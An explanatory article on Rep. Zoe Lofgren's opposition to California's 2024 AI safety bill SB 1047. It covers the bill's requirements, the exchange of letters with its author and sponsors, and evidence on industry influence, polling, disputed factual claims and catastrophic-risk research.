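# Criticism of Zoe Lofgren's opposition to California's AI safety bill SB 1047

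## What did Lofgren object to in SB 1047, and who criticized her?

In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from Silicon Valley, urged California's lawmakers to drop SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to test for and guard against catastrophic harm. The bill's author, one of the groups sponsoring it and a journalist covering it responded that she had misdescribed the bill, echoed the tech industry and deferred to a Congress that was not legislating. The legislature passed the bill at the end of that month, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

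### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024 as the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. *All Eyes on Sacramento*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Kohler, 2024), explained that the bill put duties on the companies that train the models. Other state AI laws mostly deal with what a system produces, such as deepfakes or discriminatory decisions.

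Those duties applied only to "covered models". The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds could change only with inflation.

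SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included casualties or damage on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if its actions would be serious crimes when committed by a person. The definition covered other harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

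Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and build the capacity for a "full shutdown", which meant being able to stop the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. Opponents called this a kill switch. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. An outside auditor would check compliance every year from 2026, and developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state attorney general.

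The attorney general could sue violators for damages and court orders. A violation of the safety rules could bring a fine only if it had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that took $100 million of computing. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its safety protocol and how that protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

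Two parts of the bill drew little opposition. One barred developers from silencing or punishing employees and contractors who took safety concerns to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner. The other set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen researchers' access to computing power, but only if the state budget funded it.

Lofgren's first letter, dated August 7, addressed an earlier version of the bill. In mid-August, Wiener accepted amendments, several of which the AI developer Anthropic had proposed. The main changes appear below. The descriptions of the earlier provisions largely follow the June summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024).

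| Provision | Before the amendments | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; a nine-member board, with other tasks going to the attorney general and an existing agency |
| False statements to the state | Criminal penalties for perjury | Civil penalties only |
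| Fine-tuned models | Covered above a computing threshold, whatever the cost | Covered only if the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million |
| Fines | Possible for a violation that had harmed no one | Only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat |

THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) lists the first four amendments as headline changes. The last, which limited the attorney general's power to sue before a catastrophe, was Anthropic's biggest request, and some coverage overstated it. KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, but the final text still allowed a suit for a court order at that stage.

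Two other passages relevant to Lofgren's complaints changed between June and the final vote. The California Legislature's June 5 text required developers to "implement all covered guidance", which included industry best practice and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes voluntary guidance on AI risk. The final text required them to "consider" such guidance. The definition of full shutdown also changed. In the version before the Assembly committee on June 18, the phrase "controlled by a developer" applied only to copies and modified versions of a model, although according to the committee's analysis the duty covered only models that developers themselves controlled. In the final text, the phrase applied to the original model too.

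### Lofgren's letter of August 7

Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, was the senior Democrat on the Republican-led House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The committee has jurisdiction over AI, and she cited its role in writing the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, one of the first federal AI laws. In her letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she said that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills and had not expected this one to move quickly. She wrote that she supported AI governance to guard against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but thought SB 1047 would fall short of that goal.

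Lofgren first argued that AI safety research was "still in its infancy" and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations developers would need to comply were badly underdeveloped. As she read the bill, it required firms to follow voluntary guidance that industry and NIST had not yet produced, and based their liability on that guidance. In her view, no standardized evaluation would let a developer confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm.

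Lofgren also wrote that the bill seemed "heavily skewed" toward hypothetical existential risks, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and worker displacement. Citing a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the social effects of open models, she wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or producing harmful weapons. She added that discrimination and misinformation were already a problem in people's communities.

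Her longest objection concerned open-weight models, which she called open source and whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. She argued that smaller companies had access to many advanced models only because bigger companies had released them, and that developers would stop releasing them if the law held the original developer liable for what someone else did with a model downstream. She added that the kill switch would do further damage, because no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Lofgren conceded that the dangers of open release might justify the precaution, but she thought current evidence suggested otherwise. She cited a report from the previous month in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had advised monitoring open-weight models for the time being rather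 than restricting them.

Her last objection was economic. She said companies might incorporate in other jurisdictions or decline to release models in California. As a precedent, she cited Meta, which had recently withheld from Europe, because of the rules there, its advanced multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text.

Lofgren supported the bill's CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and she told Wiener that she was confident of his good intentions. But she asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

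### The replies and the veto

Wiener answered four days later. In Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he wrote that he had first heard of her concerns when his staff received the letter, and he offered to discuss the bill with her at any time. He mainly argued that she was wrong about the bill, particularly the risks it addressed and the reach of the shutdown rule. He added that Congress had left technology largely unregulated and that California had a duty to act.

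On August 15, the day the amended bill cleared an Assembly committee, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto it if it reached him. Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa signed with her. They conceded that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Much of their argument repeated the August 7 letter. They also wrote that developers could not reasonably be expected to control everything users did with their products, and that certifying some outcomes might be impossible without undermining users' privacy, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill*.

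Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who had just written about the bill for *The Nation*, responded the next day in his newsletter, Obsolete. In *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, he called the letter "industry talking points repackaged under congressional letterhead". He also pointed to the campaign money its signers had received from the tech industry. In a later article for *The American Prospect*, he named Lofgren as the letter's organizer.

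Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker and another California Democrat, came out against the bill on August 16. She called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful" to the goal of California leading in AI while protecting consumers, as quoted in Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Lovely thought this was the first time in Pelosi's decades in Congress that she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state-level bill.

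Lofgren's third letter, which she and Eshoo sent to Assembly speaker Robert Rivas on August 19, took the amendments into account. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited Wiener with "great improvements" and welcomed the new public reporting requirements, but still asked the legislature not to approve the bill. Some of their reasons had not appeared in the August 7 letter. Repeating a point from the August 15 letter, they wrote that the country should focus on federal control of the physical tools needed to make AI-assisted weapons. They argued that a model California kept from open release could still be released in another state and reach Californians over the internet. They also feared that rules only a few large firms had to follow would give those firms influence over the regulator, and they held that state legislatures should defer to Congress on this subject. They did not name any of their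 critics.

That same week, Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at the youth advocacy group Encode Justice, published an open letter to Pelosi and all eight signers, *Setting the Record Straight*. Encode Justice was one of the bill's three co-sponsors, outside organizations that helped bring it forward. The other two were Economic Security California Action and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. Gandhi accused the members of echoing industry talking points, whether "intentional or unintentional", and of obstructing a state while Congress was gridlocked. He asked them to retract their opposition.

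The Assembly passed the bill on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom then had until the end of September to decide on it.

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that any such framework should be based on empirical evidence about AI systems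 and their capabilities. Lofgren had similarly called for evidence, but Newsom did not share all of her position. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He did not mention Lofgren or any other opponent of the bill.

Lofgren praised Newsom's veto the same day. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she repeated that rules on AI risk should be based on empirical data and that the issue belonged at the federal level, where she said Congress and the administration were both "moving on AI governance".

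After the veto, *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a commentary in the AI newsletter Transformer, accused Lofgren, Eshoo, Khanna and others of amplifying distortions of the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, took a milder approach. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto* reports that the group's president, Brad Carson, wrote to Pelosi and members who had asked for the veto. He reminded them that they had spoken in favor of SB 1047's whistleblower protections in August and urged them to lead in passing such protections in Congress.

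## Did Lofgren repeat the tech industry's arguments?

Gandhi and Lovely both said that the August 15 letter repeated the tech industry's arguments. Gandhi's phrase "intentional or unintentional" left open whether the members knew they were doing so. In *The American Prospect*, Lovely wrote that the letter echoed "a lot of language and arguments" used by Big Tech lobbyists and industry groups, but he quoted no matching passages. Two weeks earlier, in an article for *The Nation*, "California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry" (Lovely, 2024), he had compared Lofgren's remark that AI safety science was "still in its infancy" with an industry lobbyist's comment that "this is a rapidly evolving industry". The similarity is weak, since anyone who thought the field was young could have made either remark.

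The August 7 letter makes a better test. Lofgren signed it alone, and the August 15 letter repeated much of it.

### Comparison with two industry letters

By then, industry groups had been writing to California legislators for months. On March 26, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) sent a state Senate committee a letter on behalf of itself and seven other business groups. One of them, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), posted it online. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener on August 2, five days before Lofgren did. The table compares both letters with Lofgren's, which House Science Committee Democrats published.

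| Argument | Lofgren, August 7 | CalChamber coalition, March 26 | Andreessen Horowitz, August 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety standards and tests are not ready | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The bill will discourage open-weight models | Yes, through liability for others' misuse | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, mainly through extra rules for open models |
| The shutdown rule will do damage | Yes, to businesses built on a model | Yes, to open release | Yes, to security and to businesses built on a model |
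| Companies will leave or withhold models | Yes, citing Meta in Europe | Yes, by moving to other states | Yes, citing Meta and Apple in Europe |
| The federal government should set the rules | No | Yes | No, but the bill unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce |
| Perjury penalties are too harsh | No | Yes | Yes |
| Key terms are too vague | No | Yes | Yes |
| The bill neglects present harms such as discrimination | Yes | No | No |
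| There is little evidence of mass-casualty risk | Yes | No | No |
| CalCompute and whistleblower protections deserve support | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Others had already made most of Lofgren's practical objections. She and the CalChamber coalition both based their objections about open-weight models on developers' liability for what other people did with their models. The coalition also wanted California to wait for the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, to finish its work on standards. Lofgren asked for "further study", which would have had much the same effect.

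The closest match between the letters is their use of Meta's decision to withhold AI models from Europe. Andreessen Horowitz cited it when writing that the fear of developers cutting California off was not "far-fetched", and Lofgren did the same when she called the risk "not entirely speculative". Both letters cite the same July 18 article in The Verge. This is the best evidence that she or her staff drew on the firm's letter, though the article was recent tech news that both could easily have found themselves.

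Lofgren's point about entrepreneurs and the kill switch also resembles one made by Andreessen Horowitz, which warned that startups could suddenly lose access to a model if the attorney general had it shut down. Lofgren feared that the developer would "pull the plug". She did not repeat the firm's other claim, that hackers could exploit a kill switch as they could a backdoor in encryption.

Her August 7 letter also left out much of what the industry considered important. It did not repeat the objections in both industry letters to the perjury penalties, the size of the fines and the proposed Frontier Model Division. It also omitted Andreessen Horowitz's lengthy arguments that startups would soon cross the bill's computing thresholds and that federal law already prohibited bioweapons and large cyberattacks. Some of these omissions mean little, because the coalition was writing about the March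 version of the bill and legislators had since rewritten parts of it. But the perjury penalties were still in the bill on August 7.

Her later position was closer to the industry's. The coalition had written in March that "certain problems demand federal solutions". Lofgren did not make that argument on August 7, beyond noting her committee's jurisdiction, but by August 19 she and Eshoo were arguing that states should defer to Congress on this subject. They also warned that the United States could lose its lead over China, a concern Andreessen Horowitz had raised near the start of its letter. Their worry about large AI companies entrenching their dominance set them apart from those companies but not from venture capital, since Andreessen Horowitz had also said the bill would handicap entrepreneurs "to the benefit of big tech".

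Lofgren departed from the industry more clearly on whistleblowers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about the whistleblower protections, even in long letters to lawmakers. Anthropic asked for weaker protections, according to Obsolete's summary of an analysis by AI safety researcher Michael Cohen. Lofgren supported the protections in both of her August letters to state legislators. In the second, she and Eshoo also welcomed public reporting by developers, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had complained that companies' safety reports could expose confidential information to competitors.

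Her complaint that the bill neglected present harms is harder to classify as an industry argument. Neither industry letter asked for more law on discrimination, deepfakes or job losses. Wiener told her in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the bills on such harms. One of them, AB 2930, would have banned the use of discriminatory AI. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that lobbied on it, KQED reported, and its author withdrew it after a committee narrowed it to employment. If these were Lofgren's priorities, the largest companies did not share them. But her argument was useful to opponents of SB 1047, many of whom spoke favorably of other bills aimed at immediate harms, as Lovely noted in Obsolete.

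Business groups also borrowed from Lofgren. On August 9, L.A. Area Chamber (2024) applauded her opposition and announced its own, closely repeating her wording about guidance that "does not yet exist" and a bill preoccupied with "hypothetical risks". CalChamber (2024) publicized her letter the same day. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto, it cited the August 7 letter in a footnote. On August 30, the Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), and the Consumer Technology Association cited the August 15 letter to support their own complaint about uncertain liability. So similar wording in a late-August industry letter may well have come from her.

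### Similar objections from outside the industry

Several of the same objections came from groups that do not speak for large AI companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties nonprofit, wrote to the state Senate on the same day in March as the CalChamber coalition. EFF (2024) took a "support if amended" position, but the amendment it wanted would have turned SB 1047 into a bill about CalCompute. It argued that the focus on long-term catastrophe "pulls attention away" from harms already occurring, and that developers "cannot control the actions of the people who use their models". It also feared that only the richest companies could work out how to comply. EFF relied on work by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for its argument that a model's safety depends on how people use it. In August, Lofgren cited a different paper by Kapoor and colleagues.

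Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener on August 8 with EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They praised CalCompute but objected that developers would have to certify outcomes that were "difficult if not impossible" to certify (Mozilla, 2024). They compared this to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They added that makers of general-purpose tools could not control their users without harming rights such as privacy.

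A week later, the August 15 letter made the same points about certification, control of users and privacy. If its signers took them from anyone, Mozilla is a likelier source than the two industry letters, neither of which mentions users' privacy in this context. The August 19 letter cites an earlier Mozilla statement on openness and AI safety, so Lofgren's staff knew Mozilla's work. But Mozilla and its partners had their own interests in the matter. Hugging Face in particular depends on companies continuing to release open models.

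Some researchers critical of the industry shared the objection about present harms. Alex Hanna was head of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by former Google ethicists. After SB 1047 passed, Hanna said lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk and too little on preventing specific forms of discrimination, according to KQED. She would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations. In their August 19 letter, Lofgren and Eshoo drew on similar critics, citing congressional testimony by the linguist Emily Bender, which they said "directly contradicted" many of the bill's assumptions, and a paper by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe that re-examined the field of AI safety.

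Roll Call described the bill's opponents, from Google to Mozilla to the eight House Democrats, as "an eclectic mix". EFF and Mozilla asked for changes and Hanna wanted stricter rules on a different problem, while Lofgren asked the legislature to set the bill aside.

### Whom she consulted and who funded her campaigns

Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged contact with the industry in their August 19 letter, writing that their staff "constantly communicate" about AI risk with academics, civil society, companies of all sizes, open-source developers, venture capital and federal agencies. They said they had reached their conclusion after consulting extensively with the science committee's Democratic staff, mostly scientists, engineers, and legal and policy experts. They also cited fifteen committee hearings since 2019 in which AI risk had been a major focus. To show that they did not always side with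 business, they recalled fighting to keep federal law from overriding California's privacy laws, despite "intense opposition" from some in Congress and industry. They named no company or investor and did not explain how much any of these conversations had influenced them.

Lovely later wrote in *Californians want controls on AI* (2024), a Guardian article, that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz had been the first to publish the August 15 letter. That suggests someone gave the firm an early copy, but it does not show that the firm helped write it.

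Critics also cited campaign donations as evidence. In The American Prospect, Lovely examined the twenty largest career contributors to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna, as listed by OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political donations. His figures include donations from both companies' employees and their political action committees (PACs), which OpenSecrets groups together. He reported that the three members had together received more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies and AI investors. Software companies in industry groups that opposed the bill had given another $1.5 million, for a total of $4.2 million. Google was the largest source, at nearly $1 million.

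These figures show a long financial relationship between the three members and the industry, but they reveal less about Lofgren and SB 1047 in particular:

- They combine three politicians and do not give a separate total for Lofgren.
- They cover whole careers, and Lofgren entered Congress in 1995, long before anyone proposed to regulate frontier AI.
- They count only the top twenty contributors. Lovely's finding that the money made up "nearly half" therefore refers to what those contributors gave, not to everything the members raised. Smaller tech donors are missing as well, so the industry's full contribution could be larger.
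- They include gifts from employees, many of whom live in or near the three Silicon Valley districts and may have given for reasons unrelated to their employer.

Figures for Lofgren alone are rougher. In *The Nation*, Lovely wrote that she had received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" from Big Tech and venture capital. The Intercept's *Poll Shows Silicon Valley Rep. Zoe Lofgren At Odds With Her District* (2022) reported nearly $1 million from people and PACs connected with tech, most of it presumably unrelated to AI. ProPublica lists 30 payments from Google's PAC to Lofgren for Congress between October 2006 and October 2024, totaling $88,000. The PAC gave her $5,000 each year from 2022 to 2024, so its giving did not rise in the year of the bill. If it gave Eshoo and Khanna similar amounts, most of the nearly $1 million that Lovely attributed to Google must have come from its employees.

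Lovely also noted that Lofgren's daughter works on Google's legal team. Lofgren said in 2021 that this job did not influence her decisions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Democrat Opponent Of Anti-Big Tech Bills*.

Neither the shared arguments nor the donations establish why Lofgren opposed SB 1047. People who dislike the same provisions of a bill often raise the same objections, as EFF and Mozilla did. Companies also give to politicians who already agree with them, so Lofgren could have received the same donations whether or not they influenced her views. Comparing the signers with California Democrats in Congress who did not sign might reveal an effect. Lovely did not make this comparison, and he gave combined figures for only three of the eight signers.

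Her earlier record fits either explanation. In 2021 she voted against a bill to stop the largest platforms from favoring their own products. She told The Intercept that some of the antitrust bills were "poorly-drafted" and would not prevent disinformation or privacy violations. As an alternative, she pointed to the Online Privacy Act, which she had introduced with Eshoo to restrict the collection of personal data. She responded to SB 1047 in a similar way, objecting to the bill's design and saying that other harms needed attention. A critic could see a habit of protecting the industry from whichever bill was closest to passing. But the privacy bill would also have limited the data collection that large tech companies depend on, which is hard to explain as a favor to them.

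### Did she oppose her constituents' wishes?

Gandhi told the members that their opposition was "in stark contrast to what your constituents actually want", citing a poll in which 77 percent of likely California voters supported SB 1047. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's co-sponsors, had commissioned the poll. Other statewide polls that year gave very different results.

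| Commissioned or conducted by | Date in 2024 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | May | 77% | – |
| AI Policy Institute (AIPI) | July | 59% | 20% |
| AIPI | August 4–5 | 65% | 25% |
| CalChamber | August 9–12 | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI | Late August | 70% | – |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, a critic of the bill | September 13–14 | 62% | 25% |

The wording explains much of the difference. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports CalChamber's poll of 1,005 likely voters. Before the question about SB 1047, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then read that the bill would make "small startup companies" pay up to tens of millions of dollars in fines for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave. The question did not mention safety testing,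 catastrophic harm or the $100 million cost threshold, and it gave no argument for the bill. CalChamber told Lovely that the question came directly from language in the bill. Wiener called it a "manipulative push poll question", one written to influence respondents rather than measure their opinion.

AIPI, which campaigns for AI regulation, worded its questions in ways that favored the bill, though less heavily. Its late-August poll described SB 1047 as requiring safety tests and making developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". Few people would object to that, and the description did not mention costs. In July, AIPI (2024) presented arguments from both sides. Supporters warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents said the bill would harm innovation and accused its supporters of "fear mongering". In AIPI's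 August 4–5 poll, 70 percent agreed with the supporters and 16 percent with the opponents. Respondents did not hear Lofgren's arguments about open-weight models or present harms.

The September poll is the most useful for judging her position. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote it with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was skeptical of AI regulation. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of respondents supported the bill in the first question, which explained the concern that it would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry. A later question attributed three arguments to opponents: that the bill could concentrate power, that lawmakers should focus on current harms, and that long-term risks were a national matter. Lofgren had made all three by August 19. On that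 question, 54 percent of respondents sided more with supporters and 28 percent with opponents.

Her preference for federal action had more public support, depending on the question. In CalChamber's poll, 51 percent said AI policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25 percent at the state level. In the September poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34 percent thought only the federal government should regulate AI. Many Californians may have preferred a national law but still wanted a state law if Congress did not pass one.

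All of these polls sampled the whole state, and none is known to have measured opinion in Lofgren's district. The closest substitute is AIPI's July poll, in which 64 percent of voters working in tech supported the bill and 17 percent opposed it, but those workers could have lived anywhere in California. Lovely wrote in The Guardian that Lofgren had helped to stop regulation of the largest tech companies even though voters in her own district wanted it. A 2022 poll of her district, then the 19th, by the progressive group Data for Progress supports that claim for antitrust, with 58 percent in favor of the platform bill and 12 percent against. The poll did not cover AI safety. By 2024, according to Zoe Lofgren's House office (2024), she represented the 18th District, which included parts of Monterey, San Benito, Santa Clara and Santa Cruz counties.

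Gandhi also assumed that representatives should follow majority opinion, writing that their job "rests on respecting what voters want". But in 2021, Lofgren told the Daily Caller News Foundation that she based every decision on what she believed to be in her constituents' best interest. By that standard, she could oppose a popular bill if she thought it would harm them.

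## Did she misdescribe the bill and underrate catastrophic risk?

Wiener told Lofgren that some of her claims were "factually inaccurate", and Gandhi accused the eight House members of amplifying misinformation. The factual disputes were about the shutdown rule, safety standards, liability for modified models and the chance that companies would leave California. Legislators kept rewriting the bill, so whether a claim was accurate depends partly on when it was made. When Lofgren wrote on August 7, the current version was the Assembly's July 3 text, and the next version appeared on August 19, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The July text built on amendments that the Assembly privacy committee had drafted in June.

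### The disputed provisions

In a paragraph about open-source models, Lofgren wrote that developers would have to add kill switches that let them turn off an AI system "at any time". Wiener replied that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, for example through open release. The June amendments, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published with its analysis, largely support him. They limited the duty for copies of a model, which the bill called derivatives, to those the developer controlled, so it did not apply to a copy that someone else had downloaded. But that limit did not yet cover the original model, so Wiener went too far in calling the bill "clear" on this point.

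Her warning about entrepreneurs was therefore wrong for businesses that ran their own copy of an open-weight model. Businesses that use a closed model through its developer's servers already face the risk she described. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which Lofgren cited on mass-casualty risk, notes that developers of closed models can restrict or block access to them. A different provision came closer to her complaint, though neither she nor her critics raised it in their letters. The June text required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut off the resources that some customers used to train or run models. This applied only to customers using enough computing power to train a covered model, which would have excluded nearly all startups.

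Lofgren wrote that the bill required firms "to adhere to" guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist. Gandhi called this "incorrect on two counts". He was right on the first, because legislators had amended the bill in June, weeks before she wrote, to require firms to consider guidance rather than implement it.

The second criticism is harder to judge. In July 2024 NIST issued a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. Wiener accurately described it as a draft, while Gandhi wrote only that NIST had "released guidance". The document was still a draft when NIST reissued it in 2025, judging by the version cited in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Lofgren was wrong that nothing existed, but NIST had not finished the guidance most relevant to the bill.

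Neither reply answered her narrower point that developers had no standardized evaluation that could confirm with confidence whether a system could cause a critical harm. Wiener and Gandhi pointed out that the largest companies had already promised to run safety tests, but that promise does not show that a reliable test exists. But the bill required less than she implied. The June text required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty.

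Lofgren had a stronger case on liability. She wrote that the bill would hold a model's original developer liable "for a party misusing their technology downstream". Gandhi answered that if another developer spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model, responsibility passed to that developer. But this rule was not yet in the bill when Lofgren wrote on August 7. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, listed it among the new changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

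The new rule also gave original developers less relief than Gandhi suggested. It added a cost condition to the computing threshold, and responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only when both were met. Otherwise the original developer was "still responsible", as the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his *Guide to SB 1047*. Kapoor and colleagues noted that users can fine-tune away an open model's safeguards, and someone doing so would have little reason to spend $10 million. Read literally, the final wording in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would have left cheaper modifications in neither category. That was probably a drafting error, since *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version.

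Lofgren was right that developers could be liable for what others did with their models, but she left out the conditions. A developer's duty concerned critical harms, so an ordinary scam run with a released model would not have been enough. The developer also had to have taken inadequate precautions. The August amendments added that its model must have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Calvin gave the example of a malicious actor who modified a safe model but could have built a dangerous one just as easily from scratch. In that case, the original developer would not be liable.

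Finally, Lofgren saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in California. Wiener and Gandhi replied that the law would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. They were right that moving a headquarters would not avoid the law, because the bill's definition of a developer did not mention location. But a company might have been able to avoid it by withholding a model from California. Wiener thought the company would have to stop doing business in the state altogether, but the law firm Foley (2024) read the July version as covering developers that trained or provided covered models there.

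SB 1047 was vetoed, so the prediction that companies would withhold models was never tested. Wiener noted that opponents had wrongly predicted companies would leave over California's privacy law. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of regional economies, who expected balanced rules to reinforce Silicon Valley's advantage. Neither response addresses Lofgren's example of Meta, which stayed in Europe but withheld a product there.

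### Catastrophic and existential risk

Wiener objected most strongly to Lofgren's phrase "hypothetical existential risks". He wrote that the bill dealt with catastrophes humanity would survive, such as a new pathogen or a cyberattack that shut down the electric grid or the banking system, and not with "Terminator" scenarios, whatever people thought of those. The bill's list of critical harms supports him, since it included a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused $500 million in damage. "Existential" was therefore the wrong word, but Lofgren's next sentence was about mass casualties and weapons, and she saw "little scientific evidence" for those risks too.

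Her footnote to that sentence cites a paper by Kapoor and colleagues that supports her only in part. They examined the marginal risk of open models, meaning how much these models add to the danger of misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. After surveying seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, they found that existing research was "insufficient to effectively characterize" this risk. That helps Lofgren's argument against restricting open-weight models. It does less for her broader claim about "advanced models", because Kapoor and colleagues did not assess the total risk from closed models, which SB 1047 also covered. They thought the marginal risk was low in some cases but did not conclude that it was generally small. They called for more research and expected the risk to change as models improved.

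Wiener offered several kinds of evidence on biological weapons:

- Bloomberg had reported that national security experts thought models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability. One expert who had tested a model extensively said that such tools had improved within a year from "absolute crap" to "quite good".
- Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon.
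- OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models, and NIST had listed them as an area of concern.

This testimony was serious, but most of it was about where the technology was heading. The controlled studies of the time were less alarming. OpenAI had tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone in planning a biological threat. The research organization RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams had written with and without a language model. Both results appear in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Lofgren's "little scientific evidence" was a fair description of the research on measured effects in August 2024.

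The studies of GPT-4 were a weaker reason to reject the bill, because SB 1047 was written for the next generation of models and the studies could not show what those would do. In July 2024, no publicly disclosed model had crossed the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

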